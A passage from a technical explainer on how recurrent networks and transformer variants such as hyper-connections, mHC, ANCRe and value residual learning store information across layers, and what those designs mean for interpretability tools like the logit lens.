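| P, Q | (1, 0.1) | 1.0 | Q |
| Q, P | (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | P |
| Q, Q | (0, 1.1) | 0 | Q |

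All four states lie on one straight line, and the second symbol alternates along it, so no single threshold can tell whether the second symbol is P or Q. The first symbol is easy to read, since the first coordinate is above 0.5 only when that symbol is P. Subtracting the first symbol's vector leaves $(0.1, 0)$ or $(0, 0.1)$, which identifies the second symbol. The network can do this subtraction too, because it receives each symbol it produces as its next input.

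This is the exception to the averaging argument that unequal weights allow. The state is a sum of symbol vectors whose relative sizes encode their order. Giving each combination of 30 symbols and nine positions its own direction would take 270 directions, more than the 64 dimensions available, while the onion code needs only 30.

When Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size without feeding their outputs back to them, the networks learned linear codes, so a shortage of space alone did not produce the nonlinear code. The same additive update can therefore support either kind of code, and the task and the method of reading determine which one the network learns.

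Onion codes are suited to reading a list in order but would not give access to arbitrary items. The researchers did not look for them in transformers or state-space models. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists how recurrent models store information as an open question.

### Several streams instead of one

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single residual stream with $n$ parallel ones, often four. If the rows of $X_\ell$ are the streams after sublayer $\ell$, the update is

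$$X_\ell = M_\ell X_{\ell-1} + w_\ell\,f_\ell(r_\ell X_{\ell-1}).$$

The row of weights $r_\ell$ combines the streams into one input for the sublayer, the column $w_\ell$ distributes the sublayer's output among the streams, and the $n\times n$ matrix $M_\ell$ mixes the streams. The model adds the streams before the final normalisation and unembedding. *Depth Memory*, a 2026 paper, compares the set of streams to a recurrent state that is updated from layer to layer instead of from token to token, with $M_\ell$ in the role of Mamba's $A_t$.

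The mixing matrix combines streams but not the coordinates within a stream. A concept stored along $v$ in one stream may move to another, but it stays along $v$ or $-v$. The symmetry argument still applies because rotating every stream by the same $Q$ commutes with the mixing. Giving each stream its own rotation generally does not commute with it.

Without further constraints, though, mixing can change the summed stream even when the sublayers write nothing. In the toy vocabulary, "cat" has the unembedding vector $(2, 1)$ and "dog" has $(1, 2)$. Suppose two streams hold $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$. Their sum is $(4, 3)$, which gives "cat" a logit of 11 and "dog" a logit of 10. If the mixing matrix subtracts the second stream from the first, the streams become $(-2, 1)$ and $(3, 1)$. Their sum is then $(1, 2)$, which gives "cat" a logit of 4 and "dog" a logit of 5.

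Repeated mixing can also amplify the streams. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* that the product of the mixing matrices in a 27-billion-parameter model could multiply signals by up to 3,000, and training became unstable. Their version, developed at DeepSeek, requires every $M_\ell$ to have no negative entries and rows and columns that each add up to 1.

The condition on the columns restores the ordinary sum. If $\bar h_\ell$ is the sum of the streams and $c_\ell$ is the sum of the weights in $w_\ell$, adding up the rows of the update gives

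$$\bar h_\ell = \bar h_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,f_\ell(r_\ell X_{\ell-1}).$$

The summed stream is again the embedding's contribution plus the sublayers' writes, each multiplied by a single number. In the example, mixing the two streams in the permitted proportions of three quarters and one quarter changes both streams but leaves their sum at $(4, 3)$. A vector added to any single stream likewise reaches the final sum unchanged by the direct path. If the model adds its streams equally at the end, direct logit attribution works as before, and the natural form of the logit lens is to decode $\bar h_\ell$.

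Unlike in an ordinary transformer, sublayers read a weighted mixture of the streams instead of their sum, so they may use content that is small or absent in $\bar h_\ell$. The constraint also holds only approximately in practice, because the algorithm that enforces it stops after a fixed number of rounds. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses 20 rounds, in models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

Zhu and colleagues report that the inputs to neighbouring layers are much less similar with hyper-connections than with ordinary skip connections. This does not by itself show drift, because the inputs can differ even if no concept has changed direction. Each layer can read a different mixture of streams, and at the start of training successive layers read different streams by design.

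Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model of this kind with four streams and 781 million parameters. They deleted two streams at a time and then restored one of them. Restoring one stream undid between 58% and 84% of the damage to the predictions, averaged over layers, so the streams hold much overlapping information. When streams 1 and 3 were deleted, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 undid 67%, although the two had fairly similar representations.

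Peng and colleagues measured similarity with CKA, which ignores rotations, so their results can't show whether the streams share coordinates. They did not apply a lens. They point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) states that research on how trained models use their streams has only begun. Based on the algebra, a simple first test would be to compare the logit lens on each stream with the logit lens on their sum.

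### Skips that bypass several layers

Other designs let the network choose which earlier layers to add. *ANCRe* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) learns a weight for every possible skip connection, and the weights arriving at each layer add up to 1. Each weight is a single number, so it can shrink a vector but not change its direction. But if a layer gives all its weight to a much earlier vector, the writes in between are left out of the direct sum and can influence the result only through what the sublayers compute from them. The carried vectors keep their coordinates, but premise 1 no longer holds in its original form.

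Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*, keep the ordinary residual stream and add a skip connection inside attention. Each later layer combines its own value vectors with those of the first layer:

$$V'_n = \lambda_1 V_1 + \lambda_2 V_n.$$

The model still adds the attention output to the stream, so the sum stays exact. For a fixed attention pattern, each head now also adds a function of the original token embeddings that is linear apart from normalisation.

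With this extra route, the model needed about 20% less training data to reach a given loss. Skips from the second layer's values gave no significant benefit, so the gain seems to come from the original token information. If the residual stream kept early content as easy to use as the memory picture suggests, a second copy should have helped much less.

Value skips should also make layers share coordinates for a head's value vectors, because they add the first layer's values to those of the later layers they reach. In ordinary transformers, these coordinates can differ freely from layer to layer. Sharing coordinates might raise the low alignment that Jeong and colleagues found between neighbouring layers' value matrices. Zhou and colleagues report losses and task scores, which don't test this prediction, but anyone with the trained weights could check it without running the model.
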